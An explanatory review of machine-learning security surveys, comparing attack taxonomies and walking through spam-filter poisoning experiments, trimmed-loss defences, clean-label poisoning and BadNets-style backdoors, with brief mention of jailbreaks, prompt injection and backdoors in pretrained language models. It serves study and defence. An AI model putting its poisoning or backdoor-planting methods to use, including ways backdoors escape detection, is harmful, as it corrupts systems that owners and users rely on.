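# Surveys of machine-learning security: threats, recommended practices and open challenges

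## What is being attacked, and which surveys describe the attacks?

Machine-learning security is the study of how attackers can subvert software that learns from data and how its builders can protect it. Such software includes spam filters, virus scanners, driver-assistance systems and chatbots. A machine-learning system is software with at least one component that learned its behaviour from data, together with the code, files and hardware that run it. Researchers have published surveys of attacks on these systems since 2006, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published its own since 2024.

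### Rules that nobody wrote

A mail server's spam filter shows how a learned component differs from a hand-written one. A programmer could write rules that block messages containing a certain phrase or coming from a certain address. Anyone can read such a rule, and someone can find and change it when it blocks the wrong message. But the rules catch only the spam their author foresaw. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes the same problem with intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for break-ins. Experts' rules often missed new kinds of intrusion, so researchers turned to machine learning.

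SpamBayes, a spam filter that early researchers used as a test case, learns from old mail. As Huang, Joseph and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), it splits messages into tokens (roughly, words) and scores each token by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. To classify a new message, it combines the token scores into one number, assuming that the tokens are independent of each other, and compares that number with two thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure. Programmers wrote the counting procedure, but the scores come from the mail, so the same code trained on different mail would produce a different filter.

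Training means fitting those scores, and inference means using them on new messages. Larger models work the same way but with far more numbers, called parameters, and in a big neural network hardly anyone can say what a single parameter does.

Suppose also that the filter's owner retrains it every week on the new mail. Periodic retraining is typical in spam filtering, intrusion detection and virus detection, according to Huang and colleagues. It helps the filter keep up as spam changes, but it also means that strangers write part of the training data.

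### The lifecycle

An attacker can target such a filter at several points in its life cycle. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) divides that cycle into five stages.

In the first stage, problem definition, designers and other stakeholders decide what the system must do and how well. For the filter, they decide what counts as spam and whether losing an invoice is worse than letting an advert through. Data management covers collecting, labelling, checking and cleaning messages. During model construction, developers choose a learning method and fit the parameters, often using libraries and pretrained models made by others. Deployment puts the trained filter on the mail server, where its scores determine what users see. Maintenance covers everything afterwards, which here means monitoring the outputs for signs of trouble and retraining the filter. Retraining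 requires fresh mail, so part of the cycle repeats, starting from data management.

In their tables, Chen and Babar assign 51 studies to these stages, with 26 at deployment, 17 at model construction, 7 at data management, 1 at maintenance and none at problem definition. Yet they write that current attacks focus mainly on data management and model construction. The single entry for maintenance is odd, given how much early researchers worried about detectors that keep retraining.

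### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

Computer security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality (keeping secrets secret), integrity (keeping data and behaviour correct) and availability (keeping the service usable). The terms are applied to learned components in slightly different ways. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) ties two of them to the two mistakes a filter can make. Integrity fails when spam reaches the inbox, a false negative. If the filter blocks a customer's order as spam, a false positive, that is a failure of availability, because the filter is denying the service it was meant to protect. Confidentiality would fail if an outsider could work out from the filter's verdicts what was in the private mail used to train it.

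Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) caution in *SoK* that availability is hard to define for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the whole system around it. They also note that attacks on integrity and availability often use much the same methods, so the three goals describe an attack's damage better than its technique.

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. The spam filter's attacker might be a merchant who wants a rival's incoming orders to land in the spam folder. He can send mail, and some of it will end up in next week's training set, but he cannot choose the labels if staff label that set by hand. Barreno and colleagues stress the share of the training data that an attacker controls. They find it hard to see how the filter could learn anything useful if the attacker had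 arbitrary control over all of the data, so they mostly study attackers with partial control.

The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the system. The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge. In our example, the merchant would know everything about the filter, including the token scores and the mail they were computed from. In a black-box attack he knows almost nothing about the filter, and can only send messages to his own account and see where they land. Gray-box covers everything in between. Papernot and colleagues use white-box more broadly, to include attackers who have only some information about the model or its training data.

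Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli (2018) point out in *Wild Patterns* that anyone attacking a filter knows what job it does, and therefore roughly what kind of data trained it and what kind of change might matter. Researchers run white-box attacks to find out how bad things could get. The assumption that the attacker knows the whole model is sometimes realistic, since companies ship compressed models inside phone apps, where an attacker can take them apart. Barreno and colleagues follow the older habit in computer security of erring on the side of overestimating the attacker.

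### Why ordinary software security is not enough

A conventional break-in usually exploits a mistake, such as a password left in the wrong place or a missing check on some input, which a programmer can repair once somebody finds it. An attack on a learned component may need no mistake of that kind. The merchant who attacks a mail filter sends well-formed mail to a public address, and the filter's code runs as its programmers intended.

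What he exploits is an assumption underneath the learning. Write *D* for the distribution of mail, meaning how likely each possible message is to arrive and to be spam. The owner would like the rule with the lowest expected error on mail drawn from *D*. Since nobody knows *D*, training settles for a rule with a low average error on a sample, the old mail. Papernot and colleagues set out the standard theory of when this substitution is safe. If *h\** is the best rule in the family under consideration, *ĥ* the rule that training picks, and *r* the expected error of a rule, then with enough examples

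P( |*r*(*h\**) − *r*(*ĥ*)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The chosen rule is almost as good as the best one (within ε), except with some small probability δ. This guarantee holds only if the old mail and the mail the filter will later receive both come from the same distribution, *D*.

An attacker can break that condition by changing either the mail used for training or the mail that arrives later. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to one of these two changes. Barreno and colleagues call the same-distribution assumption stationarity, and they describe repairing learning methods when that assumption is broken as "the crux of the secure learning problem".

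The second gap in the promise is that it covers only average error, and a rule can have a low average error while being badly wrong about messages that almost never occur. In the extreme case, a filter could score 100% on its tests and still misjudge every message that has zero probability under *D*. An attacker can search for these messages, which ordinary correspondents will not send, so a high test score is little evidence of how the filter behaves under attack.

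Data drift even without an attacker, as fashions and the vocabulary of legitimate mail change. In the adversarial case, the data change in response to the defence. Biggio and Roli give an example from 2005, when spammers began to put their message inside an attached picture, where a text filter had no words to score. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that reads text in pictures. The spammers then covered the pictures with visual noise. Earlier training sets contained no mail of this kind because spammers had not yet had to invent it to evade text filters.

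Retraining helps with such changes but also creates a risk. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a system that keeps learning can follow slow changes in its data, but that this flexibility also gives an adversary the chance to shape what it learns. The owner may have trouble noticing if the adversary moves gradually.

Ordinary security is still necessary, because the filter runs on a server that someone could break into. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity, whereas Chen and Babar count hardware and software libraries as part of the target. In cryptography, designers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues know of no comparable proofs for widely used learning algorithms, and most defences are used because they seem to work.

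### The surveys in order of date

The first broad survey came from Berkeley. Barreno and four colleagues presented it at a computer-security conference in 2006, using an intrusion detector as the running example. It included a scheme for classifying attacks, a list of open problems and some ideas for defence that the authors called speculative. A 2010 paper by four of the same five authors appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* and was written for designers of security systems. It reviewed attacks that others had published since 2006, described attack and defence formally as a game, and applied the scheme to SpamBayes in experiments. Huang and colleagues, from Berkeley, Intel, Microsoft and Tübingen, expanded an invited workshop talk into their 2011 paper. Its main addition was privacy, which the 2006 scheme had left out.

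Many newcomers would date the field's beginning later, to 2014, when researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool a deep neural network. The attention that followed brought in people who had never worked on spam. Papernot and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University and the University of Michigan, wrote their *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey that security conferences publish) for readers scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and theory. They circulated it in 2016 and published it in 2018. Its main novelty was to follow data through a whole system, from the sensor that collects them to the action that the output triggers.

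Biggio and Roli, of the University of Cagliari and the company Pluribus One, argue that the field began earlier than commonly thought. They trace it to 2004, when two groups showed that a few changes to a spam message could get it past simple learned filters while keeping it readable. In their view, researchers on deep networks were rediscovering phenomena that the older field had already explored, and were making avoidable errors in how they tested security.

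By 2020 there was enough material on the subject for broader reviews. *Machine Learning Security* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020, in *IEEE Access*) covers attacks from training through to testing, including attacks under real-world conditions, and offers advice on how to evaluate a system's security. *Machine learning security and privacy* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2024) is a later broad review.

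Chen and Babar, at the universities of Sydney and Adelaide, came to the subject from software engineering. They posted their survey in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They compare it with twelve earlier reviews, none of which, by their account, covers secure development practice. Their survey adds recommendations for what a team should do at each of the five stages. They call Papernot and colleagues' focus on algorithms and training data outdated. That seems a little harsh, because the earlier paper covers the whole data pipeline, though it says little about how engineers should build a machine-learning system.

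The NIST taxonomy, by contrast, is meant to give people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern these systems a common vocabulary, and following it is voluntary. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), from NIST, Northeastern University and the security firm Robust Intelligence, wrote the first edition. It already separated predictive systems, such as the spam filter, from generative ones, which produce text or images. The second edition, published in March 2025, added two authors from the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. According to NIST, it updated and restructured the part on generative systems and added an index of attacks. The taxonomy is not presented as complete, and it notes that more than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024.

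*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), by Wang and Luan of the universities of Central Florida and Copenhagen, is written mainly for researchers. It covers attacks on foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many tasks. Wang and Luan treat these attacks as movements between data and models, and examine how damage to one spreads to the other. Although the subtitle calls the survey comprehensive, it largely leaves out the altered inputs that made the field famous in 2014, because Wang and Luan consider them well covered elsewhere. *From Models to Services*, a newer paper from November 2026, takes the online service as its unit of analysis and counts the company running the service among the possible attackers.

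### Broad surveys and surveys of one attack

These works all try to cover much of the field, but many more surveys examine a single kind of attack in depth. Wang and Luan list six of them for comparison, on topics such as corrupted training data or the copying of models. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) is a recent example, and it cites at least six earlier surveys of the same subject. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) is narrower still, covering only attacks that slow a model down.

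A survey's choice of topic affects how much it covers defence. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited by 16 systematisations from leading security venues into attacks and defences. Overall, the systematisations cited 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper. The five most lopsided were each built around one class of attack, and the most extreme cited 34 attack papers for each defence paper. Those that leaned towards defence were mostly about a particular defensive method. Zhang labelled the papers from their titles, citation contexts and abstracts, so the ratios are approximate, but a gap of 34 to 1 would still be large even if many papers were mislabelled.

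Narrow surveys also have little reason to examine how one attack can make another easier. Wang and Luan cite work in which tampering with the training data made a model more likely to reveal whose records it was trained on. A specialist in either problem could easily miss the connection. Wang and Luan have an interest in making this point because it justifies their own survey, but other researchers ran the experiments they cite.

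## How do the surveys classify attacks, and do they agree?

Most of the broad surveys contain a taxonomy, a scheme for sorting attacks into named categories. Five are worth comparing closely. They cover much the same attacks but group them on different principles, so two surveys may list the same attack under unrelated headings. Some common terms also change meaning from one survey to the next.

### Three axes and eight classes

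Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three independent axes with two values each, giving eight classes. The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes what the system learns by controlling some of the training data, while an exploratory attack doesn't affect training but sends inputs to the trained classifier and may also observe its outputs. The second axis is the security violation, which is either integrity (false negatives) or availability (false positives). The third is specificity. A targeted attack focuses on one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack can use any input from a broad class. Barreno and colleagues illustrate the classes with hypothetical attacks on a spam filter.

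| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | *The spam foretold*: mistrain the filter to pass one particular spam message | *The rogue filter*: mistrain the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | *The spam foretold*: mistrain the filter to pass any one of several spam messages | *The rogue filter*: mistrain the filter to block ordinary mail in general |
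| Exploratory, targeted | *The shifty spammer*: disguise one chosen spam message | *The unwanted reply*: flood one particular inbox |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | *The shifty spammer*: disguise any spam message that will then get through | *The unwanted reply*: flood any of several inboxes |

In the attack called "the spam foretold", a spammer first sends a harmless message made of the same words as the spam he plans to send later. For example, he sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" before the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart, so once it has learned that the harmless message is legitimate, it may let the pitch through as well. The attack works only if the filter retrains on the harmless message before the spam campaign starts, and it works less well if the pitch is full of words that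 strongly indicate spam.

The unwanted reply is an awkward fit for its class. The spammer puts the victim's address in the sender line of a huge campaign, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages, holiday notices and angry replies. None of that is spam, so the filter has made no mistake, and "targeted" now refers to an inbox rather than a message. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that exploratory availability attacks on learning components were uncommon. They suspected that anyone who wanted to deny service without touching the training data had easier ways to do it, but they suggested that an attacker could send many pictures to a filter with slow image processing. By 2025 Vassilev and colleagues were listing "energy-latency" attacks, which waste a model's computing resources through ordinary queries and which the eight-class scheme could already classify.

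The axes also determine the form of a game. The defender moves first and chooses a learning procedure *H*. In the exploratory game the training data *X* come from a distribution that the attacker cannot change, and training produces a classifier *f* = *H*(*X*). The attacker's procedure *A*ₑ then uses whatever he knows about *X* and *f* to choose the distribution of later inputs. In the causative game he has a second procedure, *A*ₜ, which affects the distribution of the training data too. The defender's total cost is

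Σ *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*)

where the sum runs over the later inputs *x* with their true labels *y*, and *C* is the cost of giving *x* the label *f*(*x*). The other two axes shape *C*. An integrity attack puts the high costs on false negatives and an availability attack puts them on false positives. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, and an indiscriminate one spreads it widely.

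### By stage, or by the part attacked

Papernot and colleagues classify attacks by stage (training or inference) and by the security goal they threaten. They group confidentiality with privacy because attacks on either extract information about the model or its data, and integrity with availability because both concern the model's outputs. At the training stage, they also classify attacks by whether the attacker can read the data, add to it, alter it, or tamper with the learning algorithm ("logic corruption").

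One survey arranges published attacks on the inference stage in a grid. The rows give the attacker's knowledge of the model and access to it, including whether the attacker can feed it inputs directly or must go through the camera and processing steps in front of it. The columns give what the attacker achieves, such as any wrong answer, one chosen wrong answer, or a copy of the model. Empty cells show researchers which combinations nobody has studied. The 2016 version listed no black-box attacks that force one chosen wrong answer.

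Papernot and colleagues left privacy during training out of their discussion, on the grounds that it depends only on who can get into the computer that holds the data, which is an ordinary access-control problem. A 2017 study described by Chen and Babar undermines this reasoning. In that study, a malicious supplier provided training code that made the finished model memorise its user's private data, which strict control over who could open the data files would not have prevented. The model stayed accurate, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

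Chen and Babar classify attacks by the part of the system they target. Data-oriented attacks comprise poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples. Model-oriented attacks come in seven types: Trojans, model poisoning, inference, adversarial attacks, model reuse, stealing and extraction. System-oriented attacks go through the hardware and the software that connects it to the model. Of the 51 studies in their tables, 30 cover model-oriented attacks and only 7 cover system-oriented ones. For each study, they also record the lifecycle stage, the security goal affected and any defence offered.

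### By goal, with identification numbers

Vassilev and colleagues first divide systems into predictive and generative. Within each group, they sort attacks by the attacker's goal, which is to violate availability, integrity or privacy. For generative systems they add a fourth goal, misuse, which covers attacks that get around the owner's limits on a system's output. The typical example is a jailbreak, a prompt that leads a chatbot to produce harmful material its developers trained it to refuse. Under each goal, they sort attacks by the capabilities required, such as control over training data, control over the model, or only permission to send queries.

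An index numbers the attacks. For example, evasion is NISTAML.022 and membership inference is NISTAML.033. The numbers are most clearly useful in incident reports and standards, where two organisations need to know that they mean the same attack.

The NISTAML numbers do not consistently separate attacks by goal. Prompt injection has one number, NISTAML.018, but appears under all four goals for generative systems, because an attacker can use it to crash a service, corrupt an answer, steal data or obtain forbidden output. A reader given only that number could not tell which harm was meant. Model poisoning has three numbers: .011 as an attack on availability, .026 as an attack on integrity and .051 as a supply-chain attack. Supply chain is also an odd heading to list beside the goals, since it describes how an attack arrives rather than what it is for.

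### By direction

Wang and Luan start from two assets, data and models, and ask which one the attacker uses and which one he affects. That gives four directions:

- Data to data: the attacker transforms protected data to remove the protection, by breaking encryption or erasing a watermark (a mark that shows who owns an image or text).
- Data to model: he poisons training data, retrains a model on a small harmful dataset to undo its safety training, or jailbreaks it.
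- Model to data: he uses a model to find out whose records trained it, to reconstruct those records, or to make it repeat them word for word.
- Model to model: he copies a model by querying it.

The survey presents its scheme as unified, but it largely sets aside classical adversarial examples, the best-known attack in the field, and mentions them only briefly under "data to data".

Classifying attacks by direction makes it easier to see how they combine. Wang and Luan cite a 2025 defence in which a model's owner subtly alters its answers so that any copy trained on them acquires a backdoor. The backdoor, a data-to-model attack, weakens the copying, a model-to-model attack.

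### One planted backdoor under five schemes

Suppose the owner of the spam filter switches to a language model. He downloads a free one from a public library and fine-tunes it, which means continuing its training on his own mail. Whoever uploaded the model had trained it to pass any message containing a certain odd string of characters. This backdoor may remain even though the owner's mail is clean. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived fine-tuning by the people who downloaded them.

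| Scheme | Place of the planted backdoor |
|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Causative integrity attack, indiscriminate if the string works on any spam |
| Papernot and colleagues | Training stage, integrity; poisoning or logic corruption, depending on how the uploader did it |
| Chen and Babar | Model-oriented attack; model poisoning, Trojan or model reuse |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Supply chain, model poisoning (.051); also backdoor poisoning (.023) under integrity |
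| Wang and Luan | Data to model, data poisoning |

All the schemes agree that this attack does its damage while someone is building the model and that it violates integrity. They differ on what the attacker tampered with, and therefore on who might have caught the attack.

Barreno and colleagues use "causative" to mean control over training data. An owner who took that literally would inspect the mail he trained on and find nothing wrong. Papernot and colleagues allow for tampering with the learning algorithm, which is closer to what happened here, but they describe only one training stage, and this attack took place in a training stage run by someone else.

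By contrast, Chen and Babar spread studies of tampered pre-trained models across too many categories, with one under model poisoning, another under Trojans and a third under model reuse. An owner who read only the entry on Trojans would miss the other two studies.

The attack fits the direction "data to model" if the uploader planted the backdoor with doctored examples, but not if he edited the parameters by hand, because that involves no training data. Wang and Luan use "model to model" only for copying, so that direction doesn't fit either, even though the flaw passed from his model to the owner's.

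Of the five classifications, only the one by Vassilev and colleagues has a heading that refers to the supplier, and it is the most useful for this case. It first separates predictive systems from generative ones, and a language model that sorts mail is hard to place in either group. The choice doesn't matter here, because entry .051 appears in both halves of the index.

### Conflicts over headings and words

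Some disagreements arise because the surveys classify attacks along different axes. Others look more like mistakes, or at least like inconsistent use of a survey's own distinctions.

Chen and Babar classify adversarial examples as both data attacks and model attacks. In two studies, from 2016 and 2017, Papernot and others trained a substitute model and used it to fool classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Chen and Babar list the 2016 study in their table of model attacks and the 2017 study in their table of data attacks. Either category is defensible, since the attacker changes an input to exploit a weakness in the model, but it is hard to see why two such similar experiments are in different categories.

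They also discuss membership inference as a kind of model inversion. It seems better to separate the two, because an attacker uses membership inference to find out whether a record he already has was in the training data, and inversion to reconstruct data he does not have. Vassilev and colleagues number them separately, and Wang and Luan treat them as separate families within one direction.

The opposite problem arises with stealing and extraction, which Chen and Babar list as separate types of attack. They describe stealing as theft of a model's hyperparameters, the settings its developers chose before training. But one of the two studies they list under stealing copied a model's behaviour, which is what extraction means elsewhere. A study of "copycat" networks appears both in their discussion of stealing and in the extraction rows of their table. The other surveys use one heading, and these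 examples don't show a need for two.

Wang and Luan group jailbreaks with poisoning, and the two are alike in that the attacker supplies data and the model misbehaves. But poisoning changes the model's parameters, while their own formula for a jailbreak holds them fixed. Their table of attack timing puts poisoning at training and jailbreaks at inference and deployment, and another of their tables even lists jailbreak success as a measure for data-to-data attacks. A team that followed this grouping might check its training data for a problem that arrives in the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack, where the attacker is the system's user, which correctly points a defender to the user's prompts.

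Several words cause trouble too:

- *Evasion*, for Vassilev and colleagues, means altering an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. Chen and Babar use "evasion attack" for a thief who dodges the watermark check by which an owner would recognise a stolen model.
- *Targeted*, in the eight-class scheme, describes an attack on one particular input. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish targeted poisoning, which changes the answers to a few chosen inputs, from backdoor poisoning, which needs a trigger. Wang and Luan call backdoor poisoning itself targeted.
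- *Privacy*, in the NIST scheme, covers the theft of a company's model as well as the exposure of personal data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that traditional security would say "confidentiality", and that they are following the habit of the field.

The definition of *availability* varies the most. Barreno and colleagues say it usually fails through false positives. Vassilev and colleagues define it as timely and reliable access, and count poisoning that ruins a model's overall accuracy as an attack on it. Wang and Luan say in their text that poisoning can target availability, but in a table matching ten attacks to three goals, they mark poisoning as a threat to integrity only and leave the availability column empty. Chen and Babar describe a flaw in a software library that let an attacker cause a chosen misclassification, and record it as a loss of availability, though by most definitions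 it is a loss of integrity. Counts of attacks by security goal across these surveys will therefore partly reflect differences in definition.

### Which scheme suits which job

The eight-class scheme is the best of the five for designing a defence, because it distinguishes attacks by what the defender knows when he has to choose a learning method. In the exploratory game, he chooses before any hostile input arrives and can make the attacker's job harder by keeping details of the training data secret. In the causative game, some of the training data may already be hostile, so it is too late for secrecy about the learned model to help. The grid by Papernot and colleagues adds whether the attacker's changes must survive being captured by a camera. The eight classes cover only integrity and availability, so they have no separate class for theft, such as copying the filter or learning whose mail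 trained it.

Chen and Babar's division into data, model and system is more useful for assigning responsibility, because the categories correspond roughly to the people who collect the data, train the model and run the servers. The risk is that no team takes responsibility for an attack that crosses those boundaries. An adversarial example, for instance, is data that exploits a model inside a running service, so each team could reasonably say that it was another's problem.

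An incident report needs a shared vocabulary above all, and the NIST identifiers provide one. But they sort attacks by the attacker's goal, which a company may not know in the first days after an incident, even if it knows that a model behaved strangely. The library flaw described above would also need an identifier from another system, since it belongs to the underlying platform.

The four directions are most useful for working out what might happen once an attacker has the data or the model. They give little information about who the attacker is or what the attacker wants, and a fault in a graphics processor doesn't clearly fit any of them. Wang and Luan seem aware of these limits, since they add separate tables for goals and timing and call those views complementary.

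A useful record of an attack would give the stage, the part affected, the route in and the harm, with a NIST number where one exists, because a single category from any of the five schemes leaves out too much of this information.

### Six categories from the wider literature

These five schemes are a small sample. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) tried to derive a common scheme from a larger set. Their paper is mainly about how companies handle reports of security flaws in AI products, but for comparison they needed to know what kinds of flaw academics study.

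They searched three academic databases for surveys and taxonomies published after 2020 and found 458 articles. They screened the titles and abstracts, which left 146 candidates, and kept only full-length papers that focused on attacks, covered more than one narrow type and offered a high-level classification. They analysed 11 papers, then stopped when two more produced no new category. They then tested the result against 260 research papers on AI security from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024, adding any kind of vulnerability that the surveys had missed. The final "meta-taxonomy" has six categories, which they list in a supplementary file.

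The small number of papers needed is fair evidence that recent surveys name the same main kinds of attack, but weaker evidence that they draw the lines between them in the same places, because merging taxonomies removes such differences. For example, a scheme with one category for copied models can include both a survey that separates stealing from extraction and one that does not. One researcher also decided which full papers were relevant, although three reviewed the finished scheme. The search could not have found four of the five schemes compared here, because two are too old, Wang and Luan's was published too late, and the NIST taxonomy is neither a journal article nor a conference paper.

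Piao and colleagues used their six categories for only part of their study. When they coded companies' policies, they sorted vulnerabilities by whether the target was the AI system, the model or a product feature, which is close to Chen and Babar's approach. For public incidents, they used a catalogue of AI risks from MIT that also covers harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Most of the vulnerabilities they had identified fell into a single category of that catalogue, privacy and security.

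## What can an attacker do through the training data or the training process?

An attacker can corrupt the training data or the training process so that the finished model does something the attacker wants, which researchers call poisoning. For example, a merchant can poison a rival's spam filter by sending mail that the filter will learn from.

### Two nested problems

Many attack papers treat poisoning as a bilevel optimisation, with one problem nested inside another. The inner problem is ordinary training, which Barreno and colleagues write as a search for the model with the lowest penalty on its training data. The attacker chooses some of those data, knowing that the search will follow:

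maximise *A*(*f̂*) over all *Q* in 𝒬,

where *f̂* = argmin over *f* in Ω of [ Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*) ], and the sum runs over every example (*x*, *y*) in *X* ∪ *Q*.

*X* is the clean training set, and *Q* is the set of examples the attacker adds. 𝒬 contains every set the attacker can add, so it expresses the limits on his access (for instance, "any ten messages, all labelled spam"). Each example is an input *x* with a label *y*. Ω is the family of models the defender considers, and the loss ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) is the penalty for answering *f*(*x*) when the label is *y*. ρ(*f*) measures the model's complexity, and the weight λ sets how strongly training discourages complexity. Training picks *f̂*, and *A*(*f̂*) measures how well that model serves the attacker.

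The problem is hard because *f̂* depends on *Q*. To evaluate one change to his poison exactly, the attacker would have to retrain the model. He also needs *X* and the training method, which few outsiders have. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers with partial knowledge usually build a substitute model, craft poison against it and hope that the poison also works on the real model. A cruder option is label flipping, or adding examples with wrong labels. It requires no knowledge of the model but may take many examples.

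The main kinds of poisoning differ in what *A* rewards and in the access they require.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Errors on inputs in general | Training examples, sometimes a large share of them |
| Targeted poisoning | A wrong answer on a few chosen inputs | A few training examples, often without control of their labels |
| Backdoor | A chosen answer whenever a trigger appears, and normal behaviour otherwise | Training examples or the whole training process, plus a way for the trigger to reach the finished model |
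| Poisoned federated updates | Any of these | One or more participants in shared training |

### The SpamBayes experiment

Barreno and colleagues tested availability and targeted poisoning on the SpamBayes filter. They drew sample inboxes from a public collection of 92,189 messages, 52,790 of them spam, based on the email of the energy company Enron. Their attacker could write any message body but had little control over headers, and every message he sent entered the training set labelled as spam. He wanted that label because it trains the filter to treat words in his messages, such as "invoice", as signs of spam.

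In the dictionary attack, he fills his messages with as many ordinary words as he can. Barreno and colleagues tried the word list of a spelling checker (Aspell), the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, and an idealised version with every possible word. The training inboxes held about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker controlled 1% of the training mail, or about ten messages. This is what happened to legitimate mail:

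| Training mail | Delivered | Marked spam | Marked unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Aspell words | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 83% | 12% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it contained slang and misspellings that people use. Barreno and colleagues considered a filter unusable once it lost even 10% of legitimate mail.

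The focused attack aims at one future message, such as a particular order to the rival. The attacker guesses some of its words and puts them in his own mail. At the same 1% contamination, the filter marked 23% of the target messages as spam and 71% as unsure when he guessed half the words. When he knew them all, 86% went to spam and none reached the inbox normally.

As a defence, Barreno and colleagues tried Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI (Vassilev and colleagues expand the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest"). For each new message, the defender trains small filters with and without it and compares their accuracy on a quiz set of labelled mail. The defender throws the message out if it lowers accuracy much more than a typical message does, with the threshold set at three standard deviations below the median change. RONI caught every dictionary message, and the filter went back to delivering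 95% of legitimate mail.

RONI did much worse against the focused attack. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI removed only 25% of the attack messages, and 66% of the targets still went to spam. This is probably because the quiz set contains nothing much like the targeted message, so the harm doesn't show up there. RONI also made training about a hundred times slower, and Barreno and colleagues worried that it might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam. I would give the failure to stop the attack more weight than the slower training, because computers have become faster but a defender still can't put a message that hasn't arrived in the quiz set.

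### Regression and trimmed losses

Later researchers solved the two-level problem more directly. Jagielski and others, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, attacked linear regression, in which a model predicts a number. The attacker tries to maximise the model's mean squared error. Their defence, TRIM, uses a trimmed loss. It fits a line, keeps the points closest to it, fits again to only those points, and repeats until the selection settles, which removes points that pull the line far from the rest.

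Trimming relies on the poisoned points being a minority and having large errors. The defender must also choose how many points to keep, since keeping too many leaves some poison in and keeping too few discards clean but unusual cases. An attacker can place poisoned points close enough to the clean ones to survive trimming, though each point then does less damage.

Another form of robust training divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by majority vote. Each poisoned example can then corrupt only one vote, so it is possible to prove that a small number of poisoned examples cannot change a given answer. The guarantee no longer holds when poisoned examples are in enough parts to overturn the majority. Each model also has less data to learn from.

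Availability poisoning at least tends to reveal itself, because accuracy falls. Attacks that spare ordinary inputs give no such warning.

### Poison with correct labels

An attacker who controls labels can change a model's answer to a chosen input just by adding a few mislabelled copies of it to the training data. Most research on targeted poisoning therefore assumes that someone other than the attacker labels the data, and does so correctly.

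One method, feature collision, works on image classifiers. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a dog as a cat. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a cat so that people still see a cat, but the network represents it internally much as it represents the dog. An honest labeller would label the altered picture "cat". When the defender trains on it, the model learns to classify images with similar internal representations as cats, including the dog photograph.

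Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". Inspecting labels does not help, because the labels are correct. They advise controlling who can access the data and recording where it came from, but this fails if a trusted source supplied the poisoned data. A defender can also use differential privacy to limit how much any single record influences the model, but this usually lowers accuracy. They also note that most of these attacks have been demonstrated only on images, where tiny changes are easy to hide.

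### Backdoors

In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the attacker is the company that trains the model. Training a large network took weeks on many processors, so customers paid cloud firms to do it or started from a model that somebody else had trained. Gu and colleagues built a classifier of handwritten digits that performed as well as the best honestly trained ones on the customer's test data but misread inputs that the attacker had marked. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images, changes their labels to the class they want, and trains as usual. The network learns to associate the patch with that class. A customer who tests the network on clean images won't notice the attack, because none of them has the patch.

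Later backdoor attacks, called clean-label attacks, don't use wrong labels. The attacker adds the trigger only to examples that really belong to the target class, so each example looks correctly labeled to a reviewer. This generally takes more poisoned examples, because the model can also learn the class from its genuine features. This setting is realistic for virus scanners, whose makers collect files from strangers and take the labels from other antivirus products.

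Defenders have tried to catch backdoors at several points, and each method depends on an assumption about the attack.

- Data filtering looks for training examples that the network represents differently from others with the same label. It works best when the poison is plentiful. Two well-known filters failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.
- Trigger reconstruction searches for a small pattern that pushes many inputs into one class. It assumes a fixed pattern, often in a fixed place, so a trigger that moves around, or consists of a real object such as sunglasses, can escape it.
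- Model inspection trains a second model to recognise backdoored networks. One such method required thousands of example networks.
- Repair by pruning or further training on clean data can remove a backdoor, but attackers have designed some to survive it.

There may be a deeper limit on detecting backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. A model that learns to label any image with a certain patch as a seven has learned a real pattern in its training data. The researchers behind the result could find the poisoned examples only by assuming that the backdoor was the strongest feature present.

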